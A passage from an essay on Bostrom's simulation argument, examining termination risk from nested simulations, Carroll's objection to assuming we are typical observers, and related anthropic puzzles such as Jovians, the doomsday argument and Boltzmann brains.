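Harris also argues that the limits on nesting give us a reason to accept proposition 2, that almost no posthuman civilization runs ancestor-simulations. The argument builds on Preston Greene's point that people who create ancestor-simulations risk having their own world terminated. A civilization that can't be sure it is in base reality has to worry that its simulations will overload the computers it runs on. Even if those computers can handle its own simulations, the people in them may start simulations too, and at some point one of these will overload the computers. Simulators nearer to base reality have the same fear, so they may shut down any world that starts simulating. Harris concludes that self-preservation should stop nearly everybody from creating conscious simulated people.

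One objection is that humans have not been especially careful about nuclear weapons or the climate. Harris replies that those are largely collective action problems, in which each country has a reason to carry on whatever the others do. A civilization afraid of being switched off has good reason to refrain on its own. Harris also thinks that a civilization advanced enough to run such simulations has probably survived by paying attention to risks like these.

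The fear would have to deter almost every posthuman civilization, though. If one unsimulated posthuman civilization in a thousand took the risk and ran a million simulations, there would still be 1,000 simulated histories for every unsimulated posthuman civilization. Those that took the risk could also remove much of the danger by stopping their simulated people before they run simulations of their own, as Bostrom suggests. That would not protect them from their own simulators, if they have any, but a civilization in base reality has none.

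## Should we assume that we are typical observers?

Carroll thinks step 5, the assumption that we are typical observers, is mainly responsible for the conundrum. He accepts this assumption for a group whose members know they are all basically the same, but not for a varied group when we already know something about our own place in it. In the Preposterous Universe post, he adds that calling ourselves typical is "a fake kind of humility", because it implies that typical observers are like us, which is a bold claim about beings we have never met.

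Carroll's diagnosis removes the contradiction because, without step 5, we can infer neither that we live at the bottom level nor that we live in a simulation.

### Humans and Jovians

Carroll takes the point about humility from the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007). In *Are We Typical?*, they compare two theories about life in the Solar System. One predicts that intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and far outnumber us, because Jupiter is so much larger than the Earth. The other predicts that Jupiter has no such beings. Hartle and Srednicki think it absurd to reject the first theory merely because it would make humans atypical.

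Carroll gave numbers for the example in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). Suppose that biochemistry gives even odds that a trillion Jovians exist. With H humans and J Jovians, a randomly chosen being is human with probability H/(H + J). For the 6.57 billion humans in Hartle and Srednicki's paper, that is about 0.65 per cent, whereas without Jovians it is 100 per cent. Noticing that we are human would therefore, without any observation of Jupiter, cut the probability of Jovians from one half to less than 1 per cent.

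Hartle and Srednicki say the error lies in using the factor H/(H + J). It would be correct if somebody had picked one intelligent being at random from the whole Solar System and found a human. Nobody did, and they call reasoning as if somebody had the selection fallacy. If noticing that one is human counted as a random draw, the two of them would have made two draws, and we would have to square the factor. They allow physicists to favour theories that make us typical, as long as the physicists declare this preference as a prior, a degree of belief held before seeing the evidence.

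*Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), by the cosmologists Garriga and Vilenkin, offers a way to assume that we are typical without counting this as evidence against the Jovians. The self-indication assumption gives a theory more prior weight the more observers it predicts, which cancels the penalty for making us untypical. The assumption has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom described in his podcast interview with Carroll. In his example, physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to find out whether the universe contains a trillion trillion observers or a trillion times as many. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the assumption makes the larger number a trillion times more likely.

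The Jovian example uses the typicality assumption to decide which theory is true, whereas step 5 uses it to locate us within a hierarchy that we already take to exist. If we knew that Jupiter was crowded, the assumption would imply that we are probably Jovians, and we could see from our own bodies that we are not. We have no comparable way to check which level of a hierarchy we live on. Carroll's complaint about varied groups therefore applies only if we know something that distinguishes us from the people at the bottom level.

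### Can science do without such a rule?

Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, asked how anybody could test a theory on which somebody, somewhere, makes every possible observation. His example in the podcast was the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang. Astronomers measure its temperature as about 2.7 K (kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero). Suppose a rival theory puts the average at 3.1 K, and the universe is so large that local fluctuations produce both readings somewhere whichever theory is true. Both theories then predict that some observers will measure 2.7 K, so the mere existence of such observers cannot favour either theory. But if we may reason as though we were randomly chosen observers, our reading strongly favours the 2.7 K theory, because hardly anybody would get that reading if the rival theory were true.

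Carroll had suggested judging theories only by whether they are likely to produce observers exactly like him. In Bostrom's example both theories do, and Carroll accepted that he "cannot judge between them." He called this the least presumptuous thing he could do. Bostrom replied that the universe probably is as large as in his example, and that he still believes we learn something about it from astronomy.

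Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, had made the same point against Hartle and Srednicki. Suppose a theory gives some result a probability of one in a million, and our laboratory gets that result. Normally we would reject the theory, but if ten million laboratories across the universe run the experiment, at least one of them will almost certainly get the result by chance. If all that matters is whether the result occurs somewhere, we cannot reject the theory until we know how many laboratories there are. They conclude that Hartle and Srednicki's rule "would put an end to experimental science". Under this rule, building a second laboratory would make the results from both less conclusive.

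The physicist Page (2007) objects in *Typicality Defended* that the probabilities a theory gives to all our possible observations should add up to one, and that Hartle and Srednicki's do not. Hartle and Srednicki imagine a universe that goes through many cycles, some red and some blue. With enough cycles, their method gives a probability of nearly one that we see red and also nearly one that we see blue. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) makes the same objection. The two probabilities are consistent if they mean only that *somebody* sees red and *somebody* sees blue, but then they don't measure how likely *we* are to see either colour.

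Hartle and Srednicki later conceded part of this. *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009) accepts that we can do science in a very large universe only by making some assumption about which observers we are. Srednicki and Hartle (2010) explain in *The Xerographic Distribution* that if a theory predicts several copies of us with the same knowledge and memories but different futures, it cannot by itself predict what we will see next. We also need a probability for being each copy. Equal probabilities are the simplest choice, but Srednicki and Hartle want physicists to test that choice along with the theory, and to replace either one if the predictions fail.

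So Bostrom is right that we need some rule of this kind, but a physicist can use one without treating humans as random draws from all minds that exist.

### How wide should the group be?

Bostrom contrasts his bland indifference principle, which applies only when we don't know which group we belong to, with the premise of the doomsday argument. In that argument, our place in history is evidence of when humanity is likely to die out. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity will die out after 200 billion people have lived, and a 90 per cent chance that it will last until there have been 200 trillion. About 100 billion people came before you. If you were a random draw from everybody who ever lives, your exact place in the sequence would be a thousand times more probable in the shorter history. The chance of early extinction would then rise from 10 to about 99 per cent.

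This argument requires us to treat ourselves as random members of all humanity even though we know that we live in the early twenty-first century. Bostrom doubts that it is sound, and he told Carroll a story that counts against its premise. Adam and Eve know that if they have a child, billions of people will follow. By the doomsday reasoning, they would then be improbably early in human history, so they can be almost sure that they will have no child. Adam, who is too lazy to hunt, firmly resolves that they will have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave. By the same reasoning, he can now be almost sure that the deer will come.

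Bostrom supports his weaker principle with a betting argument. If nearly everybody is simulated and everybody bets on being simulated, nearly everybody wins. He also considers cases in which 98, 99 and then 99.9 per cent of people are simulated. He argues that we could be certain of being simulated if the share were 100 per cent, so our confidence should approach certainty as the share approaches 100 per cent.

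Carroll accepts part of this. When Bostrom described a hundred people in closed rooms, most of which were painted the same colour on the outside, Carroll agreed that each person should guess that their room was the more common colour. He doubted only that the real world is like that. In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* he adopts a rule from the statistician Radford Neal, which is to use everything you know, including your memories, and then treat yourself as a random member of the group that fits it. Carroll and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about how alike the members of the group must be. Carroll's group contains only observers with exactly his data, while Bostrom's can include people with different lives, as long as the differences have no bearing on who is simulated.

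### The youngness paradox

Carroll compares the conundrum to the youngness paradox in cosmology, where assuming that we are typical also appears to put us among observers unlike ourselves. The cosmologist Alan Guth explains the paradox in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. In eternal inflation, a rapidly expanding form of space grows for ever and keeps producing "pocket universes", including ours. Their number grows by a factor of about e to the power 10³⁷ every second, so nearly all of those that exist at a given moment have only just formed.

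Guth asks whether any civilization in our visible universe is more advanced than ours, even by one second. Such a civilization would need a universe at least one second older, and those universes are rarer by the same enormous factor. A typical observer should therefore be almost certain that no such civilization exists. Guth finds it more plausible that this way of counting universes is wrong. Bousso and colleagues restate the paradox in terms of temperature. Young universes are hot, so a typical observer should measure a background temperature well above 2.7 K. They too reject this way of counting, but they keep the typicality assumption. With another method, which marks time by how far space has expanded, the preference for young universes becomes "extremely mild", according to *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011).

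The paradox is therefore weak support for Carroll's view that the assumption that we are typical is at fault. It arises because there is no single correct way to count an infinite collection of universes, a problem that a finite hierarchy of simulations doesn't have. The cosmologists also had a temperature measurement that contradicted the prediction. Whether we have similar evidence that we don't live at the bottom level depends on what people there would see.

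### What would the bottom level look like?

If bottom-level worlds look like ours, then by the principle of indifference we should expect to live in one. Nothing we see conflicts with that, since we have never simulated a civilization. If they look plainly different from ours, we know that we do not live in one, and Carroll's conclusion does not follow.

The most numerous simulated worlds could look like ours. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) describes a scenario in which a simulated twenty-third century runs thousands of simulated twenty-second centuries, each of which runs thousands of simulated twenty-first centuries. The nesting ends at about our time because people at our stage cannot yet run full simulations. People in these most numerous worlds would fail to simulate anybody, but more for lack of time than for lack of computing power.

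In Carroll's version the bottom-level worlds are coarser, but their people might not notice, because they have never seen a sharper world to compare theirs with. Bostrom adds that simulators could edit the memory of anybody who spots an error, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Ben Goren, a Preposterous Universe reader, objected that physicists observe our world in detail from subatomic particles to distant galaxies, and that no computer in our universe could reproduce all of it. This is a good argument against a simulation that computes everything we seem to observe, but a much weaker one against a simulation that fills in details only when somebody looks.

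In the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander describes bottom-level worlds that would look very different from ours. He warns at the start that readers should probably treat his anthropic arguments, which reason from our existence as observers, as trolling. He argues that a bottom-level world would have to make general-purpose computers impossible, since any such computer could run a full simulation given enough time and resources. But brains are more complicated than simple computers, so the simulators would probably have to run the brains elsewhere and send in the results. An anatomist there might open a skull and find a featureless crystal that somehow sends out nerve signals.

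We have general-purpose computers, so we do not live in that world. Alexander then suggests that the simulators need to rule out only simulations of *conscious* people. Bottom-level scientists could explain everything except consciousness, and the more trouble we have explaining it, the more we should suspect that we live at the bottom level. But we might have the same trouble in base reality if consciousness is hard to explain. His suggestion also conflicts with Bostrom's starting assumption, because copying the computations of a brain as we observe it would no longer produce a mind.

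Paul Torek replied in the comments that the phrase "with enough time and resources" misses Carroll's point that resources are finite. A bottom-level world can have ordinary physics and computers, as long as its people can never build a computer large enough to simulate another world. Torek is right about this, and his reply makes it easier for bottom-level worlds to resemble ours.

### How alike do observers have to be?

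"Looks like ours" is a matter of degree, and no two people see exactly the same things. Suppose our descendants will run a million simulations of our century, but none of them will reproduce the scratches on your kitchen table. If you concluded from seeing the scratches that you were not in one of those simulations, you would be using an argument that every simulated person could make about some other table, and they would all be wrong.

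The scratches are poor evidence because they were no more likely to appear in the original history than in any one of the simulations. A visibly crude world is better evidence, because crudeness is more likely at the bottom level than at other levels. So we can weight each level's population by the probability that somebody there would see a world like ours, without drawing a sharp line around the observers who count as like us.

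The table does this for the earlier hierarchy of one base reality, 1,000 second-generation worlds and 1,000,000 worlds at the bottom. It assumes that all the worlds have equal populations, and that base reality and every second-generation world look like ours.

| Share of bottom-level worlds that look like ours | Chance that we live at the bottom | Chance that we live in the second generation | Chance that we live in base reality |
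|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Carroll's conclusion holds when the differences between the levels are modest and fails only when they are about as large as the bottom level's numerical advantage. Even in the last row, we almost certainly live in a simulation. Evidence that we are not at the bottom therefore helps defend the simulation argument against Carroll's objection if there are levels between base reality and the bottom. If there is only one layer of simulations, every simulated world is at the bottom, and the same evidence would show that we live in base reality.

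### Boltzmann brains

Carroll's fullest treatment of typicality concerns Boltzmann brains, observers that form when particles happen to come together in the right arrangement. This is extremely rare, but in a universe that lasts long enough, Boltzmann brains would vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Many physicists argue that we don't live in such a universe, because we would probably be Boltzmann brains if we did, and we are not. Carroll replies that we cannot know we are not Boltzmann brains, because even among observers with exactly our memories and surroundings, nearly all would have formed by chance in such a universe.

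He rejects such universes for another reason. Belief in them is "cognitively unstable", because if our memories formed by chance, so did everything we think we know about physics, including our reasons for believing in Boltzmann brains. Carroll therefore gives these theories a prior probability of almost zero. The belief that we live at the bottom level has a milder form of this problem. As Birch argued, that belief casts doubt on what we know about computing in base reality, but simulated people can still have accurate memories and learn how their own world works.

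Srednicki and Hartle prefer to keep the theory and assume that we are not Boltzmann brains. Carroll thinks this looks like cheating, because it relies on a fact about ourselves that we cannot check. By the same standard, he could not simply assume that we live above the bottom level. If most observers with exactly our data lived at the bottom level, by his own rule we should conclude that we do too. But most simulated people would have different data, and we would need Bostrom's broader rule to count them.
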